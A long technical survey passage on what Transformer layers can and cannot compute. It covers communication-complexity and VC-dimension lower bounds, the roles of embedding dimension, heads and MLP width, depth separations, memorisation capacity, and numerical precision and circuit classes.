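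Suppose N = 7 and M = 8, and only triples of three different tokens count. The first token holds 0. Alice controls the next three tokens, which hold 2, 3 and 4 where her bits are 1, and Bob controls the last three, which hold 6, 5 and 4 where his bits are 1. Where a bit is 0, the token holds 1. The only pairs that add up to 8 are 2 with 6, 3 with 5, and 4 with 4, so the first token belongs to a triple exactly when Alice and Bob both have a 1 in the same position. For example, if Alice has 101 and Bob has 001, the tokens are 0, 2, 1, 4, 1, 1, 4, and the triple is 0 + 4 + 4. Alice and Bob compute the first token's output from partial sums, as before. The factor log log N comes from the extra precision that this version of the proof allows for those sums.

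In Match2, a token's own number determines which number would match it, so the query can specify that number. In Match3, whether token j is useful to token i also depends on the number held by some third token, but the attention score is computed from only two tokens. Sanford and colleagues also define a form of attention that scores three tokens at once. One such head with m = 5 solves Match3, but it computes on the order of N³ scores.

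Ordinary attention can also solve Match3 when the triples have more structure. If the other two tokens of a triple are always neighbours, two layers with one head each and m = 3 are enough, because the first layer can compute the sum of each neighbouring pair and the second can solve Match2. If all three tokens lie within K positions of each other, one layer is enough with m = O(K log N). Sanford and colleagues suggest that language may mostly involve these easier kinds of triple, such as a subject, verb and object that stand close together. Two layers can easily handle even the inputs used in their own proof. They conjecture that unrestricted Match3 is hard at any fixed depth, but could not prove it.

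### Choosing the next step in a graph search

Depth-first search explores a graph by moving from the current vertex to a neighbour it has not yet visited, and going back when there is none. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) studied only the step of choosing the next vertex. The prompt lists E directed edges, each as a source, a target and a marker, and ends with a vertex q that has exactly one outgoing edge. The model must output the target of that edge.

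They proved that a one-layer Transformer that does this for every graph with E edges on V vertices, where V ≥ 3⌈√E⌉ + 1, must have HDp = Ω(E). They state the bound in terms of the model width D, though their argument counts only the coordinates that a head returns. The bound still holds if any other function of the score replaces the exponential, with or without the division that makes the attention weights sum to 1.

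The proof again uses INDEX, with one edge for each of Alice's bits. Ma and Sojoudi arrange the bits in a square grid so that edges can share vertices. If every edge had its own pair, the graph would have only about as many edges as vertices. The source of an edge identifies the row, and the target identifies the column and the bit. For the four bits 1, 0, 0 and 1, there are two row vertices, a₁ and a₂, and two target vertices for each column. The third bit is in row 2 and column 1 and is 0, so its edge goes from a₂ to the vertex for "column 1, bit 0". If Bob wants the third bit, he changes the source of that edge to q and reads the bit from the target that the model outputs.

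The number of edges in this construction can grow like V², so one layer needs a representation size of order V² on dense graphs. With V = 1,000, the construction has 110,889 edges and a prompt of 332,669 tokens. The bound is still only linear in context length, as it was for induction heads. The bound is striking because two layers can carry out the entire search with a representation size of only O(V log V), using a constant number of heads, D = 4V + 3 and O(log V) bits of precision. Ma and Sojoudi note that the smaller representation size does not save parameters or running time. The weight matrices have on the order of V² entries in either case.

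### Why the bound is on a product

The argument depends only on the total length of Alice's message, about Hmp bits, however those bits are divided among heads, coordinates and digits. A layer with Hmp = 1,048,576 could have 64 heads of 1,024 coordinates at 16 bits, 65,536 heads of one coordinate at 16 bits, or a single head that returns one 1,048,576-bit number. When a layer falls below the bound, the argument doesn't show which factor is too small, because raising any of them enough would lift the layer above it. The argument also doesn't guarantee that a layer above the bound can do the task.

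Studying one factor requires fixing the others. Sanford and colleagues fixed the number of heads at one and showed that sparse averaging then requires mp to grow in proportion to the number of vectors in each average. If the value vector also has only one coordinate, p is the only remaining factor. *Complexity-theoretic tradeoffs between precision and expressivity in transformers* (2026) determines, to within one bit, the precision needed to compare two strings in this case.

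### Removing precision from the bound

If the precision p is unlimited, Alice can send everything in one number, so the communication argument gives no lower bound. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (Kozachinskiy, 2024) proves lower bounds for one layer even in this case, but only by limiting the size of the output MLP. Some such limit is unavoidable, because otherwise the layer could pack the whole input into one number and a large enough MLP could solve any task from it.

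The method replaces the length of a message with the VC dimension, a measure of how varied a family of yes-or-no functions is. A family shatters a set of inputs if it contains a function that produces each possible yes-or-no labelling of those inputs. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the family shatters.

A task is a single function, so Kozachinskiy and colleagues turn it into a family by splitting its input in two. One part remains the input and the other becomes a set of adjustable parameters. The split VC dimension is the largest VC dimension that any such split gives. Their example is the function

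(x₁ AND x₂) XOR (x₃ AND x₄)

with x₁ and x₃ as the input and x₂ and x₄ as the parameters. On the input (1, 0) the function returns x₂, and on (0, 1) it returns x₄. The two parameters can therefore produce all four labellings of these two inputs. Three inputs would have eight labellings. To have three different inputs, the input part must contain at least two of the four bits, which leaves at most two parameter bits and so at most four functions. The split VC dimension is 2.

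Looking up an entry in a table of n bits has a split VC dimension of at least n, because if the address is treated as the input and the table as the parameters, each possible labelling of the n addresses has a table that produces it.

In a one-layer Transformer that gives its answer at a blank token after the input, the head's output is again (A + B) / (Z_A + Z_B), plus constants for the blank token. Bob's sums amount to H(m + 1) real numbers. Kozachinskiy and colleagues treat these as the parameters of a family of functions, each of which takes Alice's sums and applies a division and then the MLP. A theorem by Goldberg and Jerrum from 1995 limits the VC dimension of such a family to a polynomial in the number of parameters and arithmetic steps, however many digits the parameters have. It follows that

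max(H, m, P) ≥ (split VC dimension)^Ω(1)

where P is the number of parameters in the output MLP. Function composition and Match3 both have a split VC dimension that grows in proportion to the input length, so neither has an efficient one-layer solution even with infinite precision.

This bound is weaker in some respects than the one it replaces. A layer can now avoid the bound with a large MLP, which made no difference before. The theorem also doesn't specify the exponent, whereas the communication argument gives linear or nearly linear growth. With a small exponent, such as 0.1, the theorem would rule out almost nothing at realistic lengths.

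The VC dimension argument also gives no useful bound for some tasks. To check whether a string is a palindrome, one compares its first half with its second half reversed. Communication complexity implies that one layer with low precision needs a large embedding dimension for this. But each possible second half matches only one first half, so no choice of parameters can give "yes" on two inputs, and the VC dimension that results from this split is 1. No proof could give a useful bound that holds at infinite precision, because a small layer can recognize palindromes if it has enough precision. Kozachinskiy describes a layer of constant width that adds up the differences between symbols in mirrored positions, each divided by a different power of 10. The sum is 0 exactly when the string is a palindrome, which a small MLP can check, and O(N) bits of precision are enough.

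Dooley and colleagues extended the VC argument to any fixed number of layers. A softmax Transformer of fixed size with real-valued weights has VC dimension O(N⁴). The set of all yes-or-no functions of N bits has VC dimension 2^N, so there are some that the Transformer cannot compute with any choice of weights. Even if attention packs the whole input into one number, the MLP that unpacks it must therefore grow with N for the model to be universal.

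Their result for a single task is less useful. A Transformer with fixed weights has a split VC dimension of O(N⁶), but a task over a finite alphabet of s symbols has one of at most N log₂ s. For binary strings of length 1,000, that maximum is 1,000, so the bound rules out no task. It does rule out some tasks when the tokens can hold arbitrary real numbers. For example, suppose the first few tokens encode a real number and the others specify which of its binary digits to return. If the number of digits that can be requested grows faster than N⁴, no Transformer with fixed weights can return every one correctly.

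## What do embedding dimension, heads and MLP width each make possible?

The communication bound constrains only the product Hmp, so it doesn't distinguish one large head from many small ones. For some tasks, though, the difference between them is exponential. For example, several small heads can easily do tasks that a single head can do only with an enormous MLP. There are also tasks that one large head can do but no realistic number of small heads can.

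### Embedding dimension: averaging over a list

Sanford and colleagues isolated the role of the embedding dimension with their q-sparse averaging task, in which each token must average the vectors at the q positions it lists. The vector z(j) at position j has d coordinates and length at most 1.

A head solves this if it splits its attention equally among the listed positions and gives the others almost none. The values can be the vectors z(j). The keys are harder to choose because the same keys must work for every possible list. For each list, some query must give the q listed keys the same score and all other keys a lower one.

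For q = 2, one solution gives position j the key (j, j², j³, j⁴). The query for the list {2, 5} is then c(140, −69, 14, −1), and the score of position j is

c[100 − (j − 2)²(j − 5)²]

The product of squares is zero at positions 2 and 5 and positive everywhere else. With six tokens and c = 2, the scores are 168, 200, 192, 192, 200 and 168, and positions 2 and 5 each get 0.4998 of the attention. The same method works for any q with keys of 2q coordinates, so m only needs to be of order d + q, however long the context is. But the coordinates become very large, reaching N^(2q), which is 2⁴⁴ for q = 2 and N = 2,048. Sanford and colleagues place their keys on the same curve and state this version of the result for infinite precision.

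The main construction uses numbers with few bits and slightly longer keys. Each of a key's m′ coordinates is chosen at random to be 1/√m′ or −1/√m′. If m′ is at least some constant times q log N, there is a single choice of N keys for which every list has a query whose inner product is exactly 1 with each listed key and between −½ and ½ with every other key. Multiplying the query by about 2 ln(4N/ε) then keeps the error of the average below ε.

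For N = 2,048, q = 3 and ε = 0.1, that factor is 23. The listed positions score 23 and the others at most 11.5. Even if all the others reached 11.5, they would together receive only 0.7% of the attention. The head needs an embedding dimension of order d + q log N and a precision of order log((q/ε) log N), so the number of bits grows only like log log N.

The proof that mp has to grow with q is a reduction from set disjointness in which Alice holds the list and Bob holds the vectors. Take q pairs of tokens, with d = 1, and give Alice and Bob one bit each per pair. The first token of a pair holds +1 if Bob's bit is 1 and −1 otherwise, and the second always holds −1. Alice lists the first token if her bit is 1 and the second if it is 0. For example, if Alice has 101 and Bob has 001, she lists tokens 1, 4 and 5, which hold −1, −1 and +1, and the average is −⅓. In general, the average is −1 if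 Alice and Bob never both have a 1 for the same pair, and at least −1 + 2/q if they do, so the output of a head with an error of at most 1/(2q) is enough to distinguish the two cases.

Bob knows all the vectors and can compute the output once Alice sends him the query, which has mp bits. Solving set disjointness takes at least q bits of communication, so mp must be at least a constant times q. With the random keys, mp is within logarithmic factors of this minimum.

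### The same task without attention

A fully connected network that reads all N tokens as one long vector needs at least Nd/2 units in its first hidden layer, as long as q is at most N/2. Each unit in that layer starts from a weighted sum of the input coordinates. With too few units, some set of vectors u, not all zero, produces the same sums as its negative −u, so the network gives the same output for both, however large its later layers are. But a token that lists one nonzero vector from that set and q − 1 zero vectors should give opposite outputs for u and −u, so at least one output must be wrong by at least 1/q. For N = 2,048 and d = 64, the minimum is 65,536 units.

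A recurrent network needs at least (N − 1)/2 bits of memory, even for q = 1 and d = 1. Halfway through the input, it must have stored every vector it has seen, because a later token may refer to any of them, just as Bob may ask for any of Alice's bits in the INDEX problem. At N = 2,048 this is 1,024 bits, or 64 numbers of 16 bits each, so the bound rules out almost no real network at that length. At N = 1,048,576 the network needs 32,768 such numbers.

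The comparison with recurrent networks somewhat overstates attention's advantage. An attention layer keeps the keys and values of all N tokens available, so its total working memory also grows with N, although the number of weights and the size of each token's vectors stay small.

### Too few heads

Sparse averaging needs only one head because all q vectors play the same role. Yu and colleagues study tasks that combine G different features. Each feature is the minimum of some function over a fixed set of positions that covers at least a quarter of the input, and the output is a smooth function of the G minima. With enough features, these tasks can approximate any continuous function of the sequence.

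If a one-layer Transformer has G heads, two coordinates per head are enough. Each head finds one minimum and the MLP combines them. For an error of ε, the number of parameters grows like (1/ε)^γ, where γ depends on how hard the functions in the task are for an ordinary two-layer network and not on the length of the sequence. With H heads, where H is smaller than G, the number of parameters grows at least like (1/ε)^k, where

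k = (N/4 − H − G + 1) / ((m + 1)H + 1) − 1

Halving the error multiplies the bound by 2^k. For a task with four features and three heads with m = 2, k is 49.6 at N = 2,048 and 100.8 at N = 4,096. With a fourth head, the exponent no longer depends on N.

The lower bound comes from a feature that no head attends to closely. Many settings of the tokens that matter for this feature give nearly the same head outputs. By the pigeonhole principle, some pair of inputs has correct answers at least 3ε apart but reaches the MLP as vectors only about ε^(k+1) apart, so the MLP must be extremely steep. Yu and colleagues cap every weight at 1, so this steepness requires many hidden units. Without the cap, a few very large weights could make the MLP just as steep, so the theorem bounds a combination of MLP width and weight size.

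With m = 128, three heads give only k = 0.3 at N = 2,048, though k rises to 19.6 at 32,000 tokens.

Yu and colleagues trained one-layer models with one to five heads on a task with four features, using sequences of 8 to 128 tokens. With three heads or fewer, the error grew with sequence length. With four, it fell to around one part in a million and no longer grew with length. The same transition appeared when they held the total width of all heads at about 32.

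They found similar thresholds near 12 heads for a two-layer model that had to pick the right passage for a search query, and near 10 heads for a four-layer image classifier. These results are weaker evidence because nobody knows how many features those tasks have, so there is no predicted threshold to compare with, and because the models with more heads were also wider. For deeper models, Yu and colleagues conjecture that the total number of heads across all layers must be at least G.

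### Heads that are too small

Transformers usually divide the model width D equally among H heads, so each head has dimension m = D/H, and adding heads makes each one smaller. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that this can limit the attention patterns a head can produce. For N tokens, a head's scores form an N × N table of inner products between vectors with m coordinates, so the table's rank is at most m. A head can produce any pattern of positive attention weights on any N linearly independent token vectors if m is at least N, but if m is smaller, it cannot produce some patterns on some inputs.

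Their example has two tokens and m = 1. If the tokens' vectors are the single numbers 1 and 0, the second token's query is 0 whatever Q is. Both of its scores are then 0, so it cannot split its attention ¾ to ¼.

BERT-large, a language model from 2018, has a model width of 1,024 and was trained mostly on sequences of 128 tokens. The width is divided equally among the heads, so with more than eight heads, each head's dimension m is smaller than the sequence length. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that scores on a question-answering test fell slightly as the number of heads increased, from 90.89 with 8 heads to 90.61 with 16 and 90.45 with 32. They proposed setting m to the sequence length regardless of the number of heads.

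That advice now looks poor, because m = N is the degenerate case in which one head can hold the whole input. The theorem's requirement is also strong. A head must be able to produce every pattern, including dense and irregular ones, though it may use different weights for each input. Sparse patterns need only about log N coordinates, according to earlier work cited in *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2024).

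Amsel and colleagues asked whether many small heads can replace one large head, and they studied a single natural function instead of arbitrary patterns. The function takes N points and a query point y, all unit vectors with d coordinates, and returns the point closest to y. The squared distance between a point x and y is 2 − 2x · y, so the closest point has the largest inner product with y. One head with m = d can find it for any N by using the points as keys and a large multiple of y as the query.

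Heads with a smaller m do badly even when there are only two points, x₁ and x₂. The right choice depends on the sign of (x₁ − x₂) · y, which involves all d directions equally, while each head sees the points in only m of them. For a fixed relative squared error ε and a large d, Amsel and colleagues prove that the number of heads must grow like a power of d/m, with an exponent proportional to 1/ε. For errors below about 1/d, it must exceed a constant times

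2^(d − (m+1) log₂(2d/m))

For d = 64, this expression is 2⁵⁰ at m = 1, 2²⁸ at m = 8 and 2¹³ at m = 16. At m = 32 it is ¼, so the bound is trivial. In general, the bound becomes trivial once m reaches about half of d. A second theorem covers larger heads, for a version of the task that adds a fixed number to each distance and uses much longer vectors. For that version, either the number of heads or the size of their output weights must be exponential in d − m, even when m is 99% of d.

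These bounds are stronger than the communication bounds because they hold with infinite precision and allow each head's attention weights to be any function of the m coordinates and the full query. They also show that the product Hm can be a poor measure of a layer, though it is a good one for other tasks. For example, Amsel and colleagues mention earlier work in which the number of examples that a multi-head layer can memorise depends on exactly this product.

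A second layer helps when there are few points. With two points, a random head with m = 1 picks the right one more than half the time, by a margin of order 1/√d. A second layer can then take a majority vote over about d³/ε² such heads. Amsel and colleagues conjecture that no Transformer of fixed size with m < d works for every N, whatever its depth.

Their experiments used standard Transformers with 16 points and d = 64. The task was to find the farthest point from each point instead of the nearest, because the nearest would be the point itself. One-layer models with m = 64 learned the task accurately, but models with 128 heads of m = 32 did not, although their attention layer had 64 times as many weights as a single full-size head. Extra layers narrowed the gap but did not close it.

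*Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) reports the same kind of failure for in-context regression, where a model must infer a numerical rule from examples in its input. Across a range of model sizes, Transformers failed at this task unless m was nearly as large as the number of input coordinates. The paper proposes scoring functions that have full rank but require less computation than an unrestricted D × D matrix.

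Most models keep m between 64 and 128, although model width has grown from 512 in the original Transformer to 8,192 in one of the LLaMA models. It's unclear how much they lose by keeping m small. Random points on a sphere have no preferred directions, which is the worst case for a small head, but the vectors in a language model may differ mainly in a few directions that matter for a given comparison. Amsel and colleagues note that replacing the weight matrices of trained Transformers with lower-rank ones often doesn't hurt performance.

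### What a free MLP can hide

The size requirements given above for sparse averaging leave out the MLP that turns a list of positions into a query. In the proof by Sanford and colleagues, this MLP is a lookup table with one entry for every possible list, or about 1.43 billion entries for N = 2,048 and q = 3. They justify leaving it out by noting that MLPs are universal approximators, but that property doesn't limit how large the MLP must be.

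This construction still works when the MLP's size is counted, because the table has structure. The network can add up the keys of the q listed positions instead of looking up the ideal query. If the keys have enough dimensions, they are so close to perpendicular that the sum's inner product is close to 1 with each listed key and close to 0 with every other key. The table then needs only 2,048 entries, one for each key. However, m has to grow like q²/ε² times a power of log N, which is larger than before but still far below N when q is small and N is very large.

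When a function has no such structure to exploit, the size of the MLP it requires depends on how much an MLP of limited depth can compute with a given width and on how many weights it takes to store arbitrary answers.

### Telgarsky's sawtooth

Each MLP in a Transformer has one hidden layer, but a stack of layers with attention switched off works as a deep MLP. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, gave a simple example of a function that is cheap for deep networks and very expensive for shallow ones. It starts from the tent map

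f(x) = ReLU(2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½))

which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. As x moves from 0 to ½, f(x) runs through the whole interval from 0 to 1, and as x moves on to 1, f(x) runs back again. Applying f a second time therefore draws the tent twice, with the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 at x = 0, ¼, ½, ¾, 1. Each further application doubles the number of straight pieces. After k applications there are 2^k, and the network has only two units in each of 2k layers.

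A shallow network cannot produce that many pieces. The sum of a function with a pieces and a function with b pieces has at most a + b pieces, but applying one to the output of the other can give ab pieces. A network with w ReLU units in each of l layers therefore has at most (2w)^l pieces, a bound that grows polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

To turn this into an error bound, Telgarsky takes 2^k evenly spaced points at which the sawtooth alternates between 0 and 1. A function with t pieces crosses the value ½ fewer than 2t times, so the points split into at most 2t runs, and the function stays on one side of ½ within each run. If t is much smaller than 2^k, most points lie in runs of three or more, and the function is on the wrong side of ½ at no less than a third of those points.

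For k = 43, the deep network has 86 layers of two units and gets every point right. Every two-layer network with up to 524,288 units per layer gets at least one sixth of the points wrong, as does every four-layer network with up to 512 units per layer.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states a stronger version from 2016. For every sufficiently large L, there is a network with depth and size of order L² that no network with at most L layers and 2^L units can approximate. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) compares this with Boolean circuits, where reducing the depth can also force the size to grow exponentially. Telgarsky cites Johan Håstad's 1986 proof that shallow circuits of AND and OR gates need exponential size to approximate parity (whether the number of 1s in the input is odd).

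The sawtooth is an extreme function. Its slope is 2^k, so when k = 43, changing the 43rd binary digit of the input can change the output from 0 to 1. The advantage of depth also depends on measuring a network's size by its number of units. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) confirms that a network with one hidden layer needs at least 2^k − 1 units for k tents, while a deep network needs three units per layer. But it also shows that depth brings little or no benefit if we measure size by a norm of the weights that accumulates from layer to layer. Each tent doubles the slope, so under such a norm the deep network's size also grows exponentially with k.

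*The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2015) constructs functions of d variables that a small three-layer network can approximate but a two-layer network can approximate only if its width is exponential in d. The separation takes only one extra layer, and the slope of these functions grows only polynomially with d. The functions are radial, meaning that they depend only on the length of the input vector, whereas each hidden unit of a two-layer network responds to a single direction. Amit Daniely published another separation between two and three layers in 2017.

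Amsel and colleagues credit Eldan, Shamir and Daniely with the original depth separations, although Telgarsky's note on the sawtooth is a few months older. The proof by Amsel and colleagues for small heads uses a similar idea, but replaces a hidden unit that depends on one direction with a head that depends on m directions.

### Storing arbitrary answers

Suppose an MLP has to memorise n examples, that is, return a given label for each of n given inputs. Classical constructions use about n weights. Eduardo Sontag showed in 1997 that at least (n − 1)/2 are necessary if the inputs can be any n distinct points. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) proved in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* that about √n weights are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the points are separated by a minimum distance. Their network is 12 units wide and about √n layers deep.

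Their network first projects the inputs onto a line so that any two are at least 2 apart, then divides them into about √n groups of neighbours. For each group, the weights contain two very long whole numbers, one listing the locations of the group's points and the other listing their labels.

Suppose a group has points at 3, 9 and 14 with labels 1, 0 and 1. In binary, with four bits per location, the first number stores the locations as 0011 1001 1110, and the second stores the labels as 101. For an input at 9, the network selects these two numbers and reads the locations in order. The second location, 1001, matches the input, so the network returns the second label, 0. It reads the bits with Telgarsky's tent map, which doubles a number at each step to bring the next binary digit to the front.

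Using fewer weights therefore doesn't reduce the total storage. There are 2ⁿ ways to assign yes-or-no labels to n inputs, so the network needs about n bits in total, however it divides them among its weights. Vardi and colleagues show that with B bits per weight, where B is at most √n, n/B weights are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors. For n = 1,048,576, this gives 65,536 weights of 16 bits or 1,024 weights of 1,024 bits, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

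Using more than √n bits per weight does not further reduce the number of weights needed, because a ReLU network with W weights has a VC dimension of at most order W², whatever the precision. A network with L layers needs about n/L weights, so a shallow network cannot use far fewer than n weights, even at very high precision.

*The Cost of Robustness* (2025) extends the method to robust memorisation, where the network must return the right label throughout a small neighbourhood of each example. If the neighbourhoods are small enough, the numbers of weights and of bits per weight both remain of order √n, up to the same logarithmic factors.

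For a Transformer, each example is a whole sequence of N tokens. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) proves that, up to logarithmic factors, √n weights are necessary and sufficient to memorize n sequences with one label each. The length N barely affects this count, because the same weights process every token. A feed-forward network would need at least one weight for every coordinate of all N token vectors just to read the input.

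One Transformer construction has a width of 14 and a single attention layer. An MLP first assigns a number to each token, for instance 1 to a, 10 to b and 100 to c, so the sequence a b b has the sum 21 and b a c has the sum 111. With all queries set to zero, the attention layer only averages these numbers. The average determines the sum, and a second MLP looks up the label for that sum. Because a sum ignores order, reordered versions of a sequence with the same last token need the same label unless the token vectors include positions.

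If every token in every sequence has its own label, the number of weights needed rises to about √(nN). Kajitsuka and Sato proved that a Transformer with hard attention needs at least about this many, but left open whether the same is true for softmax. They conclude that attention can identify sequences with few weights, and that the feed-forward layers are the bottleneck because they have to store the labels.

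None of these constructions resembles a real model. For a million sequences, the Transformer would have on the order of a thousand layers and a thousand bits per weight. If the number of bits per weight can grow no faster than log n, the counting argument shows that fitting n yes-or-no labels takes at least about n/log n weights, which is close to the classical figure.

### Facts in trained Transformers

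In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) measured how wide a trained one-layer Transformer must be to memorise random facts. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, as in "Paris, capital of, France", and the model must predict the object from the other two. For data sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, they found that the smallest width that reached perfect accuracy grew logarithmically with the number of facts. A power law did not fit the measurements.

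Most of the storage is in the embedding table, which holds one vector for each token. Basareh and colleagues describe capacity as growing exponentially with width, but the embedding table also grows in proportion to the number of facts, because every subject has its own token. With 49,920 facts, the smallest model has a width of 19, with 4,617 weights in its attention layer and MLP and about 316,000 in its embedding table. Counting all of these weights, Basareh and colleagues find between 2.04 and 2.19 bits of information per parameter for the six largest data sets.

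Their other experiments support this reading. When they replaced 9,216 subjects and one relation with 96 subjects and 96 relations, the number of facts stayed at 9,216, but the embedding table had far fewer rows and the necessary width rose from 6 to 45. Storage across the whole model changed much less, from about 2.2 bits per parameter to 1.8, so the model needed the extra width to make up for the smaller table.

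Basareh and colleagues summarise earlier studies that found about 2 bits per parameter for invented biographies and 3.6 for random sequences. All these figures are far below the 16 or more bits that a weight usually occupies, and they depend on how well the training goes. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as earlier work had done, the necessary width grew as the number of facts to the power of about ¾, instead of as the logarithm of the number of facts.

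Adding layers helped less than one might expect from the theorems. With width fixed at 8 and depth up to 16 layers, the number of facts a model could memorise grew more slowly than the number of layers. The deeper models used more of the fixed training budget before they succeeded, so part of the shortfall may come from training rather than from what the networks could express.

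## How many bits of precision does a Transformer need?

The measurements by Basareh and colleagues concern the bits that a network stores in its weights, but the precision p also limits every number it computes from them, including the scores, attention weights and averages. An attention head needs on the order of log N bits to average over N tokens. A Transformer of constant depth cannot count beyond a fixed limit if it has a constant number of bits, and it stays inside the circuit class TC0 even with far more than log N bits. These results all depend on when the network rounds its sums.

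### Fixed point and floating point

Computers store fractions in two main formats. A fixed-point number has a sign, some binary digits before the point and some after it. In an eight-bit format with four digits before the point and three after it, 6.5 is

+0110.100

because 6.5 = 4 + 2 + ½. A floating-point number works like scientific notation. It has a sign, a mantissa that holds the leading digits, and an exponent that says where the point goes. The same value is

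+1.101 × 2^(+2)

This also takes eight bits: one for the sign, three for the mantissa digits after the point, and four for the exponent and its sign. The mantissa always starts with 1, so the computer does not store that digit.

The fixed-point format runs from −15.875 to 15.875 in steps of ⅛. The floating-point format reaches 240 and can represent numbers as small as 1/128, but its steps grow with the size of the number. Between 4 and 8 they are ½, and above 128 they are 16. Fixed point therefore represents 6.625 exactly, while floating point rounds it to 6.5. Floating point represents 96 exactly, but that number is too large for fixed point.

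When a result falls between two representable numbers, the computer normally rounds it to the nearest one. When a result is too large to represent, some models of arithmetic replace it with the largest representable number and others with a special value for infinity. The IEEE 754 standard, which *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (2026) adopts, includes positive and negative infinity and NaN ("not a number").

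### Averaging with log N bits

Suppose a head attends equally to N tokens, M of which hold a 1 and the rest a 0. The head should return M/N, which has N + 1 possible values, so a format needs at least log₂(N + 1) bits to distinguish them.

A constant multiple of log N bits is also enough. If N is a power of two, log₂ N binary digits after the point represent 1/N and every M/N exactly. For other N, the computer must round the weight 1/N, and the N small errors add up. With f digits after the point, each weight is off by at most 2^(−f−1), so the average is off by at most N · 2^(−f−1). Neighbouring averages are 1/N apart, so the head can distinguish them if f is slightly more than 2 log₂ N, or about 40 digits for a million tokens.

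Theorists often let the precision grow like log N, both for this reason and so that a single number can identify a position. Kolaitis and Sengupta do this in their survey.

### From a Transformer to a threshold circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that TC0 circuits can simulate such a Transformer if its depth is constant. They assume that each token's whole vector fits into c log₂ N bits for some constant c. The circuit carries out each layer in five steps.

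1. For every pair of tokens, it computes the exponential of the attention score. This depends on 2c log₂ N bits, so the circuit can use a lookup table. One AND gate recognises each of the N^(2c) possible settings of these bits, and one OR gate for each output bit collects the settings in which that bit is 1. With the NOT gates, the table has depth 3.
2. For every token, it adds up N of these exponentials to get the softmax denominator.
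3. For every pair, a second table divides the exponential by the denominator and multiplies the result by the value.
4. For every token, it adds up the N results.
5. For every token, a third table applies the MLP and the residual connection.

The tables need only AND, OR and NOT gates, but the additions need majority gates. To add the floating-point numbers, the circuit first multiplies them all by the same power of two, which turns them into whole numbers. An exponent with O(log N) bits is at most a power of N, so these whole numbers have polynomially many digits.

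To add N whole numbers, the circuit processes each column of binary digits separately. Majority gates with some inputs held constant can test whether a column contains at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to N. If a column has at least five 1s but not six, its count is 5, or 101 in binary. Each count has about log₂ N digits, so this step replaces N numbers with about log₂ N numbers. A constant number of further steps adds these, and the circuit then rounds the total back to p bits.

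If s is the depth of the adding circuit, each layer of the Transformer takes depth 9 + 2s, and the token embeddings take another 3. The total is

3 + (9 + 2s)L

which does not depend on N. The number of gates is polynomial but can be enormous. With c = 1 and N = 1,000, each table in step 1 has a million rows, and there are a million pairs.

The circuit is also uniform, because a machine can print it while storing only the current layer, token, pair and table row, each of which takes O(log N) bits. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) shows log-uniformity, a stricter condition on how easily the circuit's structure can be computed.

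The simulation shows only that TC0 circuits can do everything these Transformers can. According to *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), theorists conjecture that TC0 contains tasks these Transformers cannot do.

### Polynomially many bits

This proof fails when numbers have N bits, because a lookup table for two tokens would have at least 2^(2N) rows and an N-bit exponent can shift a number by about 2^N places. Chiang (2024) proved in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* that the limit still holds for softmax Transformers whose precision grows like any fixed power of N.

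Chiang replaces the tables with circuits that do the arithmetic. TC0 circuits can multiply and divide numbers with polynomially many bits, and can multiply N of them together. They can therefore compute an exponential from its Taylor series, using a number of terms proportional to p.

To compute a sum, Chiang groups numbers of similar size into blocks. Two numbers belong to the same block if their exponents differ by less than ⌈2p + log₂ N⌉, or if a chain of such neighbours connects them. The numbers within a block are close enough in size for the circuit to add them exactly. The blocks are so far apart that only the largest block total affects the rounded result, unless that total lies exactly halfway between two representable numbers.

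For example, let the significands (mantissas written as whole numbers) have three bits, and take the sum

5 × 2⁷ + 6 × 2⁵ + 7 × 2⁻⁸

The first two numbers form a block with the total 832, which is exactly halfway between the nearest representable numbers, 768 and 896. The third number is only 0.027, but because it is positive, the correct result is 896. If it were negative, the result would be 768. The circuit therefore needs only the total of the largest block and the sign of the next one.

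With N bits of precision, a head can pack the whole input into one number. The extra bits do not help more in Chiang's model because its MLP is an ordinary one of fixed size, which cannot apply an arbitrary function to the packed number. By contrast, the construction by Merrill and colleagues that recognises every set of binary strings uses an unrestricted function as its last step. The MLP's fixed size also explains a second result in Chiang's paper, that average-hard attention with exact fractions also stays in TC0, provided that the weights are fractions and the network has no layer normalisation.

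### What a constant number of bits can count

In the eight-bit fixed-point format, the smallest positive number is 1/8, and anything below 1/16 rounds to 0. If a head attends equally to N tokens, each attention weight is 1/N before rounding. When N is 17 or more, all the weights round to 0, and the head returns 0 whatever the tokens contain. With f bits after the point, this happens once N exceeds 2^(f+1). The floating-point format also has a smallest positive number, so the same thing happens there, starting at N = 257.

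The failure looks different if the network rounds after every addition and replaces any sum that overflows with the largest representable number. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses these rules. The softmax denominator now stops growing at 15.875. Its reciprocal is 0.063, which rounds up to ⅛, so every attention weight stays at ⅛ however long the input is. If M tokens hold a 1, the head returns M/8 until M reaches 127, where the result hits the maximum of 15.875. Any larger M gives the same result, so the head cannot distinguish 127 ones from a million.

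Li and colleagues proved that any Transformer with constant depth and a constant number of bits per number can compute only what AC0 circuits can, even if its width grows like a power of N. Each multiplication, division or exponential involves a constant number of bits, so a small table can replace it. Sums of many numbers are harder to handle, because computing them exactly takes majority gates, which AC0 circuits lack.

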